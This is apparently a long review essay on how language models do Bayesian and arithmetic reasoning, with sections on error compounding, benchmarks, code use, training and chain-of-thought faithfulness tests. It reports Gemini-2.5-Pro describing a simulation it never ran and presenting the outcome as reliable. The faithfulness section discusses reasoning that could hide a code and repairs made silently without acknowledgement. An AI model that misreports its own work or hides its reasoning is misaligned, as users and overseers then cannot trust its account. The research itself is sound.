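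Models can carry a wrong value through many steps. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model, keep a ledger without written reasoning. For each record, the model had to add two numbers and write how many records it had processed. When Serval raised one count in the model's history by 10, all 20 runs were still 10 too high about 20 steps later. With a reminder of the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

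Inherited errors are also common in newer models. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis over many turns, found that errors in memory, in managing intermediate results and in propagation made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The largest group was turns that were correct in themselves but used a wrong earlier result.

However, propagation and self-conditioning don't make flawless solutions rarer, because both begin only after the first slip. The chance of a flawless solution is the product of each step's chance of being right *given that every earlier step was right*. Self-conditioning makes flawed solutions worse and harder to correct, but it can't explain the first slip, which is often the only one in a cage solution of about a dozen calculations.

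If the error rate rises with length, even when every earlier step is correct, flawless solutions are rarer than pⁿ predicts. A falling success curve alone can't establish such a rise, as Serval points out, because a constant error rate also produces a falling curve. The curve's shape can help distinguish the two. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested GPT-4o on puzzles that require rearranging a sequence. It solved 78% of those that needed at least 10 moves and 34% of those that needed at least 30. A constant error rate would have given 0.78³, or 47%, at 30 moves.

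Guo and colleagues propose that the error rate at step d is ε₀ + γd/L. Here ε₀ is the starting rate, γ sets how fast the rate grows, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still use its earlier results well. They fitted these quantities to the success curve and didn't measure the error rate at each step. They also exclude short arithmetic problems from their account, so we can infer little from it about the cage problem.

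### Repeated errors and repairs

Flawless solutions can be more common than the formula predicts when a model's errors recur on the same problems. Suppose a model never slips on half of its problems and slips on 4% of operations in the other half. It gets 98% of operations right on average, but it completes 77% of its 15-step solutions without a slip, rather than the predicted 74%, because the slips fall in fewer solutions. However, trying again may give the same wrong answer.

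Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, found both repeated and repaired errors. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit code. This took 196 calls to software tools, and the model had to carry four numbers from each call to the next. In the basic version, the tools did all the arithmetic. Through one provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of them (62%) produced the right one. If each step had a 99% chance of success, only about 14% would have done so.

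The observed 62% is still consistent with the compounding formula, which gives that figure at a success rate of 99.75% per step. Another 71 runs through the same provider produced no code, some because the researchers had aborted them. Counting all of these as failures lowers the implied rate to 99.2%. The formula also assumes that steps fail independently, which was not fully true here, since seven of the long runs skipped exactly the same eight rounds of the computation and no successful run did.

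In a harder version, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic. It calculated each result three times and returned the majority answer. It typically slipped by subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³² from a sum. It often corrected this by comparing the sizes of the numbers, and the majority vote removed most of the remaining errors. Nearly all the runs that still failed did so because the first copy carried a number forward wrongly.

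Voting works well against independent slips. If each of three attempts is wrong 2% of the time, two or more are wrong only 0.12% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that voted at every step and completed a puzzle of more than a million moves without an error. Some steps needed far more votes than others, a sign of repeated errors.

Repair also changes the formula. Let ε be the chance of a slip at each step, and c the chance that a wrong value becomes right again at the next step. The chance of having the right value after n steps is then

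$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

With c = 0 this is (1 − ε)ⁿ, the compounding formula. With ε = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the chance of being right after 15 steps is 0.86 instead of 0.74, and it never falls below c/(c + ε) = 0.83. Dziri and colleagues derived a bound of this form, but they treated recovery as luck and assumed that c was much smaller than ε, so they argued that transformers would fail rapidly as problems grew. Their argument was reasonable for GPT-4, which got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right in their tests. Newer models that reason at length have a lower ε and a higher c, though no study cited here measures the two separately.

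Results from 2026 depend heavily on the task. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) separates finding a solution to a mathematics problem from carrying it out. Given a sketch of the solution, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 attempts within one block of reasoning and 168 within eight, so it rarely failed at this second step. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional worlds where one event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences in one set-up, but fell less in another. This coding task is only loosely comparable to multiplying fractions.

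### When a slip changes the answer

The log-odds form of Bayes' rule shows how large a slip has to be to change the choice of cage. If a slip multiplies the likelihood ratio by a factor k, it adds ln k to the posterior log-odds. Write x for the log-odds and q for the posterior:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad \frac{dq}{dx} = q(1-q)$$

A small slip therefore moves the posterior by about q(1 − q) ln k. The multiplier q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.0475 at q = 0.95. The choice of cage changes only if adding ln k changes the sign of the log-odds.

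One of the graded GPT responses shrank a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to about 1.055. Here k is 0.703 and ln k is −0.352. With prior odds of 1.5 for cage A, the correct posterior odds are 2.25 and the posterior is 0.692. The slip lowers the odds to 1.58 and the posterior to 0.613. (The approximation gives 0.617.) Cage A is still the right choice. The same slip has different effects with other priors:

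| Prior for cage A | Correct posterior | Posterior after the slip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.905 | A, unchanged |
| 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.613 | A, unchanged |
| 0.45 | 0.551 | 0.463 | changes from A to B |
| 0.3 | 0.391 | 0.311 | B, unchanged |

This slip changes the choice only when the prior is between 0.400 and 0.487. The die experiments set the prior with a ten-sided die, so it was always a multiple of 0.1. The only multiple in that range is 0.4, where the correct posterior is one half and either cage is a right answer. The slip therefore could not have turned a right choice into a wrong one in those experiments.

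Larger slips can also leave the choice unchanged. In the worked example, the posterior for cage A is 0.231, and tripling the odds for A would raise that posterior only to 0.474, still below 0.5. This helps explain why so many of GPT-4's wrong posteriors still led to the right choice.

A small slip that changes the choice lowers the chance of being right by the difference between the two cages' posteriors, which is 10 percentage points in the row with a prior of 0.45. The slip with k = 0.703 can change the choice only when the correct posterior is below 0.587, so it never lowers that chance by more than about 17 points. Because these losses are small, efficiency scores are especially poor at revealing small slips.

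When a solution contains several slips, their values of ln k add up. If the slips are independent and equally likely to favour either cage, they partly cancel, and their typical total grows with the square root of their number. Four slips that each have a standard deviation of 0.4 give a total with a standard deviation of 0.8, which is the noise that Mu and colleagues estimated for one of GPT-4's two types. So as solutions get longer, the chance of a flawless one falls much faster than the chance of a right choice.

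This tolerance does not apply when the task is to report the posterior. If the posterior is near one half and the allowed error is 0.01, a slip of about 4% in the odds is already too much. The tolerance also does not protect against an error in the final comparison.

### Why the method might come before the calculation

GPT-4 learned the method before the arithmetic, perhaps because Bayes' rule appears in the same form in thousands of textbooks and web pages, while a product such as 0.4³ × 0.6⁴ may appear nowhere in the training text. A model can learn the formula from repetition but has to calculate most products itself.

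*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) provides the closest evidence. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimated how much each of five million training documents had affected the answers of two Cohere models. For mathematics questions of the same type, such as finding the slope of a line, the same documents tended to be influential whatever the numbers were. Many of these documents showed a procedure as a formula or as code. The answers to the mathematics questions almost never appeared in the 500 most influential documents, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger.

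This fits the first half of the explanation, that a model learns a procedure from repeated examples and applies it to new numbers. But Ruis and colleagues chose question types that the models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and none of the answers required a fraction. The study therefore doesn't show why calculations fail.

Older work on number frequency supports the second half. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) reports that models did arithmetic better with numbers that were common in their training text. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. Dziri and colleagues found that the intermediate calculations behind correct answers had appeared more often in training than those behind wrong ones. Both results are correlations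 in early models, and common numbers also tend to be small and round.

A single model can also be better at setting up a calculation than at carrying it out. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025, *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*) asked Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models either to write the expression that solves a word problem or to evaluate a given expression. Without a chain of thought, the models were much better at writing the expression. Adding a chain of thought raised accuracy at evaluating by 59 points on average, but raised accuracy at writing the expression by only 18 points with numbers and 7 with letters.

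Another possible explanation for Cheng and colleagues' result is that evaluating "12 × 50/60" requires several operations in a row, which are hard to fit into one pass through the network, while writing the expression requires recognising a relationship. On this account, models would be worse at calculating than at choosing a method even if every product were common in the training text.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that changing certain weights in a model with about seven billion parameters damaged its arithmetic but left its logical reasoning intact. In one word problem, the altered model wrote exactly the same chain of thought as before and failed only at the calculation. The paper suggests that the model may have memorised its arithmetic, or that precise calculation may depend on a narrow part of the network that the change disrupted.

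Good evidence shows that method and execution are separable, and some evidence suggests that familiar numbers make execution easier. It is still a conjecture that GPT-4 learned Bayes' rule before it learned to multiply reliably because the rule recurs in its training data and the products don't. Mu and colleagues didn't test this directly, since they compared three finished models whose training data OpenAI hasn't published. A direct test would measure how often one model sets up Bayes' rule and then multiplies correctly at each stage of its training, scoring the two steps separately and using both common and rare fractions.

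## What longer reasoning and code execution change

The GPT models that miscalculated the cage problems wrote short solutions and had no calculator. Current models can write thousands of tokens before answering, and many can run programs. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal of Oxford measured the effect of each change. They tested the same models on the same inference problems with reasoning on and off, then also gave one model a programming environment.

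### ProteinWorld and 20 Questions

ProteinWorld is a made-up science in which the solver must work out which class a protein belongs to. A language model invents names for the classes, attributes and experiments, and software links them with random numbers, so the training text can't contain the answers. Each world has eight classes, eight hidden attributes and six experiments. The solver receives every distribution, the prior and the results so far, and replies with a probability for each class. Each class is the true one once in each of five worlds, which makes 40 runs of six experiments.

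In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and a formula gives the posterior. In the hard version, the attributes depend on each other nonlinearly and the experiments add noise. The likelihood then has no formula, so the researchers computed the reference posterior by simulation.

The other task is the game 20 Questions, with 40 animals as targets. No outside source gives the probability of each answer for each animal, so the researchers asked the model for these probabilities and combined them using Bayes' rule. They then compared the result with the model's overall judgement of how well each animal fitted all the answers. A model can do well on this test even if its judgements about animals are wrong, as long as they are consistent with each other.

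For both tasks, Filbry and colleagues measure the distance between the reference posterior p and the model's posterior q by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\ln\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}$$

D is zero when the model and the reference agree, and very large when the model gives almost no probability to a hypothesis that is still possible under the reference. The researchers wanted to penalise this error heavily because a hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence comes later.

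Without reasoning, all five open models in the study diverged far from the reference after a few experiments. By the end of a run, they gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian solver did. Three of the five have a reasoning mode. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, switching it on brought the divergence close to zero, however many results the model had to combine. Google's Gemma-4-31B-it then did as well as the Bayesian solver. Reasoning also produced a large but less complete improvement in 20 Questions, where Gemma's judgements stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

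### A posterior that a formula gives

Filbry and colleagues illustrate the simple version with a smaller world of four classes. An experiment shows that a protein's "helix-torsion index" is −1.4657. The index follows a normal distribution in each class, and all four classes have a prior of 1/4. The likelihoods in this table follow from the stated means and variances:

| Class | Mean | Variance | Likelihood | True posterior | Gemma, no reasoning | Gemma, reasoning |
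|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.7836 | 0.4302 | 0.354 | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.9432 | 0.8075 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.357 | 0.033 |
| Thalassogen | 1.2265 | 0.2086 | below 10⁻⁷ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cryovitin | −0.1218 | 0.0160 | below 10⁻⁷ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without reasoning, Gemma ranked the classes correctly and ruled out the right two. But it put the odds of Xylocorein against Nebulase at 1.8 to 1, when they should be about 29 to 1. The divergence is 0.32. If the task had been only to name the class, as in the cage experiments, this answer would have counted as correct.

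With reasoning, Gemma wrote down the formula for the normal density,

$$\frac{e^{-(y-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}$$

and evaluated it for one class after another. For Xylocorein it wrote:

1. The difference from the mean is −1.4657 − (−0.7836) = −0.6821, and its square is 0.46529.
2. Dividing by 2 × 0.4302 = 0.8604 gives about 0.54080, so the exponential is about 0.58226.
3. The coefficient is 1/√(2π × 0.4302) ≈ 0.6082.
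4. The likelihood is 0.6082 × 0.58226 ≈ 0.35413.

It then applied Bayes' rule and checked that the posteriors summed to one. The quotient in step 2 should be 0.54078, and the likelihood should be 0.35417. These errors are about one part in ten thousand and disappear when the posterior is rounded to three decimals.

Filbry and colleagues report that models with reasoning generally set up this kind of problem correctly. Some of the errors they found were arithmetic slips in evaluating the density. In the others, the model used up its reasoning budget before normalising and gave a partly updated distribution as its answer. This matches the diagnosis that GPT-4 used the right method but failed in the calculation, though such failures are now much rarer.

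The evidence for that description is thin, however. It comes from reading reasoning traces, and the paper doesn't count the errors of each kind, whereas Mu and colleagues did for the cage problems. The published examples come from two small worlds, and Filbry and colleagues call this part of their analysis illustrative. The evidence that the posteriors were nearly right, which is the low divergence over 40 runs, is much stronger than the evidence from the traces about why some of them weren't.

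The models also kept checking their arithmetic for thousands of tokens after they had reached the correct posterior. Filbry and colleagues treat this as waste, and it would add many tokens to a long series of experiments. But which calculations are correct isn't known in advance, and the same checking may catch errors when they occur. With eight classes and six results, a solution requires evaluating 48 densities, at about six operations each. If each operation were correct 99.9% of the time, only about 75% of solutions would be free of errors. Filbry and colleagues don't test whether accuracy falls when a model checks less.

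### A posterior that needs a simulation

The example of the hard version has four other classes and two experimental results. Most of the information comes from the second experiment, which can give 1 or 0 and gave 0. The probability of a 0 is 1/(1 + eᵐ), where

$$m = -2.0779\,\tanh(a_1) + 0.9817\,a_2^2$$

and a₁ and a₂ are two hidden attributes. The second attribute tends to be larger when the square of the first is larger. To get the likelihood for a class, the solver has to average over every combination of attributes that a protein of that class could have. *Monte Carlo sampling* replaces this average with one over N random draws:

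$$p(y \mid \theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p\left(y \mid a^{(j)}\right)$$

Filbry and colleagues gave this problem to Gemini-2.5-Pro, a reasoning model that Google released in 2025. The last row of the table is the divergence calculated from the published posteriors:

| Class | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
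| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| *Divergence* | | 1.07 | 4.9 | about 0.001 |

With reasoning only, Gemini set the problem up correctly, recognised that no formula would work and rightly chose Monte Carlo sampling. It could not run a program, so the sampling never took place, but it described drawing the samples and called the outcome "a reliable estimate of the likelihood". The posterior it then gave assigns a probability of 0.847 to a class that should have 0.261.

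We know this only from a summary, because Google's interface doesn't show the model's full reasoning, and the summary may have left out some rough calculation. The behaviour isn't universal, since Gemma-4-31B-it recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation by hand.

When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it reasoned about signs instead. A result of 0 is more likely when the first attribute is positive, and that attribute is nearly always negative in Luminase and Somatoplexin, so Gemini gave both classes a probability of zero. Filbry and colleagues say the mistake was to ignore that the attribute can vary enough to change sign. This can't be the main explanation for Luminase, where the attribute averages −0.5855 with a standard deviation of 0.117, so a positive value would be five standard deviations from the mean. A 0 is not that rare even when the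 attribute is negative, and averaging the formula over Luminase's attributes gives it a probability of about 0.10. Gemini made a conceptual error, rather than a slip in calculation, by treating an unlikely result as impossible.

With access to Python, Gemini wrote a program that draws a million values of the first attribute for each class, uses each one to draw a value of the second, and calculates the likelihood of both results. The program then averages the likelihoods and normalises them, which gave a posterior of 0.266 for Somatoplexin. Across all 40 runs, code brought the divergence close to zero and let Gemini match the Bayesian solver.

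Filbry and colleagues attribute the small remaining differences in this example to sampling noise. With the reference's 30,000 draws per class, that noise should change these posteriors by a few thousandths at most. The gaps of 0.012 for Chronocortin and 0.014 for Luminase look too large for that, so the program or the reported numbers may contain a further error, though it would hardly matter here.

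### What a program can't repair

Letting a computer do the arithmetic goes back to the program-aided language models of 2022, which wrote a short program for each problem instead of calculating in text. Nafar and colleagues found that this removed GPT-4's errors on small problems but not on the largest. Gemini's simulation shows that a newer model can also use code for calculations that nobody could do by hand.

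ProteinWorld states all the probabilities in the prompt, so it doesn't test whether a language model can choose the right ones. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, using programs that fit a statistical model to data. Suppose the data are daily counts with a mean of 4 and a variance of 12. A program might assume a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean. It would run without errors and return a posterior, but it would badly understate how much the counts vary.

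When Xu and colleagues asked language models to write such programs from neutral descriptions, 15% to 47% of the programs that ran contained a wrong statistical assumption of this kind. Ordinary software tests caught none of these errors, because they checked only that a program ran and returned finite numbers of the right shape.

Comparing a program's predictions with the data works better. For the daily counts, one can simulate data from the fitted model and check whether they are as spread out as the real counts. On 200 programs with deliberate errors, a set of such checks detected 62% without a correct program to compare against, and 78% when they also compared each program with a small library of standard models. The checks wrongly flagged 2% of the correct programs.

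The checks also helped models repair their programs. On errors that a reader couldn't find in the code alone, GPT-5.1 repaired 33% when told only that something might be wrong, and 92% when told which feature of the data its program failed to reproduce. Claude Sonnet 4.6's repair rate rose from 75% to 100%. Telling Claude that its program had passed the ordinary tests lowered its rate to 25%. Each figure comes from only about twelve attempts, but the statistical checks' advantage also holds when Xu and colleagues pool the models.

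A one-off puzzle has no data to check a program's result against. If a model writes a program for the golden-sheep problem and gives the host's choices the wrong likelihoods, the program will return the wrong posterior even though its arithmetic is correct.

Moving more of the work out of the model doesn't always help either. BED-LLM, a system for 20 Questions, uses the model only to get the probability of a particular answer for a particular animal, and does the rest of the inference in ordinary software. When Filbry and colleagues rebuilt it with current reasoning models, it guessed the animal no more reliably than the same models playing the whole game themselves. That comparison scores only the guesses, so it doesn't show that the models' posteriors were as accurate as the software's.

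### Newer frontier models

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models on posterior probabilities and on the decisions that follow from them. The model receives a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. It must report the probability of the outcome for a new case and, in separate prompts, choose an action under stated costs.

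The researchers divide the total loss from a bad decision into two parts. Suppose acting is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.7, and the true posterior is 0.6. A model that reports 0.75 has a *belief loss*, because acting on its report would be a mistake. A model that reports 0.6 and acts anyway has an *optimisation residual*, because its action doesn't fit its report. The residual can be negative, as when a model reports 0.75 but rightly doesn't act.

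With reasoning on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no loss of either kind when the cases had zero features or one. Without reasoning, only 87% to 90% of GPT-5.5's decisions on these easy cases fitted the probability, even when the prompt supplied it. With a medium amount of reasoning, it reliably chose the right action. GPT-4o also sometimes failed at the decision step, computing a posterior for one cage and naming the other.

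Losses returned with three or five features, mainly as belief loss. This is partly because the prompt doesn't say that the outcome depends only on how many features are present. For example, a new case might have two of five features. The table has 50 cases with two features, but there are ten possible pairs, so only about five of those cases have the same two. If 30 of the 50 had the outcome, the reference posterior is 0.6. A model that uses only the exact matches might find that two of the five had the outcome and answer 0.4.

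Neither answer contains a calculation error. When Sun, Wang and colleagues recalculated the reference from exact matches, the models' belief loss fell, which suggests that some models had made this other assumption. More reasoning or a calculator wouldn't determine which answer is right, because the prompt doesn't say which cases are comparable.

### Training on a Bayesian solver's guesses

Another remedy is to train the network itself to update better, so that it doesn't need long reasoning or a program. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. From these choices, the model has to infer the user's fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price.

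Before training, Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, chose correctly 37% of the time in both the first and the last round, barely above the 33% expected by chance. A Bayesian program improved from 58% to 81%. Prompting the models to reason step by step didn't meaningfully help. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

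Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of each model on the flights that users really wanted and another on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its wrong ones. They trained only on flights and then also tested the models on hotels and on real products from a web shop. These are Gemma's scores in the last round:

| Task | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
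|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Models learn more from the Bayesian program's guesses, even though some are wrong, than from the right answers. In the early rounds, the evidence doesn't determine what the user wants, so a model trained on the right answers has to reproduce choices it couldn't have inferred. The program's guess always follows from the evidence so far. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same ranking on all three tasks.

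*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines what this training changed inside Gemma. On the paper's test set, the model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on right answers. Probes could also read the program's posterior more accurately from the first model's activations. Transferring these internal beliefs to the second model improved its recommendations, but they were still worse than the first model's. The two models therefore seem to differ both in what they infer about the user and in how well they use those inferences.

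The trained models recommend a flight without writing any calculation, so this training doesn't fix the slips in GPT-4's written solutions. It lets the models compute a better approximation in a single pass through the network. That approximation is still less accurate than the exact program on simulated users. Qiu and colleagues got better results on simple tasks by asking the model to rate the user's preferences and having software choose the flight. They leave open whether the training would help larger models or reasoning models.

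Training can also improve a model's decisions without improving the posteriors it reports, as Sun, Wang and colleagues found when they rewarded models only for good actions. Rewarding only accurate posteriors improved the posteriors, but not necessarily the actions.

### Combining evidence and choosing it

In ProteinWorld, software uses the model's posterior to pick the next experiment, so the good results there don't show that a model can choose its own evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the experiment behind *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*. A player faces four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time, and the others half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is biased. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds.

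All four buttons start with a probability of 0.25. If the player presses button A and it shows red, its probability rises to

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.375$$

If it shows green, its probability falls to 0.0625. The best strategy is to always press the most probable button available. A player who does this and then names the most probable button is right 67.8% of the time, averaged over games of different lengths. The 46 people who finished all 100 of their games averaged about 61%, as did the best models.

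To separate how well players chose evidence from how well they combined it, the researchers calculated how often a Bayesian would have named the right button after seeing the results of each player's presses. The gap between that rate and 67.8% is the loss from poor sampling, and the gap between that rate and the player's actual score is the loss from poor inference. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but the sampling loss by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, several models combined evidence at least as well as people, but every model still chose its evidence less well than people did.

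The smaller gain doesn't seem to come from less reasoning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when choosing which buttons to press, and about 2,000 to 5,000 when making its final decision.

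## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Longer reasoning made the posteriors in ProteinWorld more accurate, so writing the text must help somehow. But a model can write steps that don't lead to its answer. For example, Gemini-2.5-Pro described a simulation it had never run, then gave a posterior that can't have come from it. We therefore need a separate test of whether an answer relies on the written steps. Most such tests change the text and check whether the answer changes too.

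### Five ways to intervene

The simplest test cuts the chain of thought short and asks for the answer at once. If the model already gives its final answer after the first line, that suggests it didn't need the later lines, but it may also have guessed. In the worked cage problem, cage B has a prior of 0.7, so a model can correctly name cage B without calculating anything. An early answer of 0.231 to a question about the posterior would be much better evidence that the model didn't need the later lines, because it is unlikely to guess that number.

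Cutting the text also shows only what the model can do without it. A model that can reach 0.231 without the written fractions may still have used them when they were there.

Another test inserts a mistake and lets the model continue. Suppose an experimenter changes the likelihood for cage A from 8/729 to 80/729. A model that uses this number should report a posterior of 0.75 instead of 0.231 and switch to cage A. A change to 9/729 would raise the posterior only to 0.253, so the model would choose the same cage whether or not it used the changed number.

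The model has to rewrite everything after the mistake. If the old last line still names cage B, the model may just copy it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) notes that models that read a chain tend to follow its stated final answer. Even if the model writes a fresh continuation, an unchanged answer could mean either that it ignored the text or that it read the mistake and corrected it.

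Paraphrasing the written steps tests whether they contain a hidden code. A model could in principle store information in its choice of words or punctuation, where a reader wouldn't see it. Rewording the steps should destroy such a code and make the answers worse. If the answers stay as good, there was probably no code, but the result would be the same if the model didn't use the steps at all.

Replacing the steps with filler, such as a row of dots, tests whether the model only needed the extra passes through the network. If dots help as much as sentences, the benefit didn't come from the sentences' content. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a stricter version, which replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful only if the answer changes. A changed answer doesn't show which step mattered, though, and the change may be partly due to the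 model's unfamiliarity with a row of dots.

Unlearning changes the network rather than the prompt. The experimenter trains the network briefly until it no longer produces the content of one written step, then asks the question again. A changed answer suggests that the network needed that content. This method suits steps that state a stored fact. But a network may calculate the product of 8/27 and 1/27 afresh each time, so training against that product could damage multiplication in general. A changed answer also doesn't show that the network read the content in its own text, because it could have depended on what was stored in its weights.

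### The first results

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran all of these tests except unlearning on a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model. The model answered multiple-choice questions after writing roughly four sentences of reasoning. The last two columns below show the approximate share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the chain or added a mistake, averaged over all the places where they did so.

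| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers depended heavily on its written steps in algebra and hardly at all in easy science questions. Answers can also depend on the written steps without becoming much more accurate. This happened on LogiQA, an unusual case where the steps changed many answers but barely improved accuracy.

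Filler text didn't raise accuracy on any task, and paraphrasing the written steps hardly changed it. Both results are evidence against the idea that the written content hides some other process that produces the answer.

How much a model relied on its written steps also depended on its size. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing steps more often than one with 175 billion did. The researchers then varied the difficulty by using sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Models gave the same answer with and without written steps more often when the model was larger or the sum was easier.

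The figures for added mistakes probably understate reliance on the written steps somewhat. Another language model wrote the mistakes, and the researchers judged at least 80% of them plausible, so some may not have been real mistakes. Multiple choice can also hide an effect. In one reprinted example, the right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the added mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is closer to 6%. If the model had picked the closest option, it would have given the right answer, and the test would have recorded no reliance.

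### Planted slips and silent repairs

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) looked at what models do after a planted numerical error. They took correct solutions to school word problems by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, changed one number, deleted everything after it and had the same model continue. They checked by hand that each error would lead to a wrong answer if the model did not correct it.

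In one problem, someone eats 60 yogurts, which cost $5 for four. The researchers changed the number of four-packs in the written solution from 15 to 16.5, and the model multiplied 16.5 by $5 to get $82.50 instead of $75, so its answer relied on the text. In another problem, a 10-acre farm grows 5 tons of grapes per acre. The researchers changed the 5 to a 7 in the sentence before the multiplication, but the model still wrote 10 × 5 = 50 and reached the right answer without mentioning the 7.

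Yee and colleagues call such a recovery unfaithful. They call a recovery faithful if the model states that there was an error. "Silent" and "acknowledged" are more precise terms, since a model can acknowledge an error and still misdescribe how it calculates. A reader who checks a silent recovery line by line finds a wrong number followed by a right answer that doesn't come from it.

All three models recovered more often when the planted number was too large by 101 than when it was too large by 1. They also recovered more often when random typing errors came before it. The two kinds of recovery didn't move together:

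| Model | Larger error | Typing errors in the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | More acknowledged, fewer silent | More acknowledged, fewer silent |
| Claude 3 Opus | Slightly fewer acknowledged, many more silent | Slightly fewer acknowledged, more silent |
| Llama 3 70B | Slightly more acknowledged, many more silent | Slightly fewer acknowledged, more silent |

The researchers conclude that separate mechanisms produce silent and acknowledged recoveries, but GPT-4's results could also come from a single process. If one process detects errors and the model writes about only the glaring ones, larger errors will turn silent recoveries into acknowledged ones. Claude's results are harder to explain this way, because its acknowledged recoveries became rarer as the errors became more obvious. According to the paper's summary, whatever made one kind of recovery more common made the other less common,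 but larger errors made both more common in Llama 3.

The position of the error also mattered, although the researchers tested this only on GPT-4. The model recovered most often when the wrong number was a miscopy of one that appeared correctly earlier in the text, less often when it was the wrong result of a calculation, and least often when that wrong result appeared twice. Position affected silent recoveries less than acknowledged ones. In a cage problem, a wrong likelihood is the wrong result of a calculation, so the text doesn't contain the right value for the model to copy. Once the solution uses that likelihood in the next product, the wrong value appears twice, which is the case where GPT-4 recovered least often.

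Planted errors are therefore awkward to design for cage problems. An error has to be large to change the choice of cage, but models repair large errors most often.

Reasoning models have more opportunity to correct mistakes. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes a test that places an unhelpful thought at the start of the model's reasoning and then lets the model keep reasoning, so that it can return to the problem. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, similarly planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of Qwen3-4B and three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. They then checked separately whether the reasoning ended in the right result and whether the model gave the right answer afterwards.

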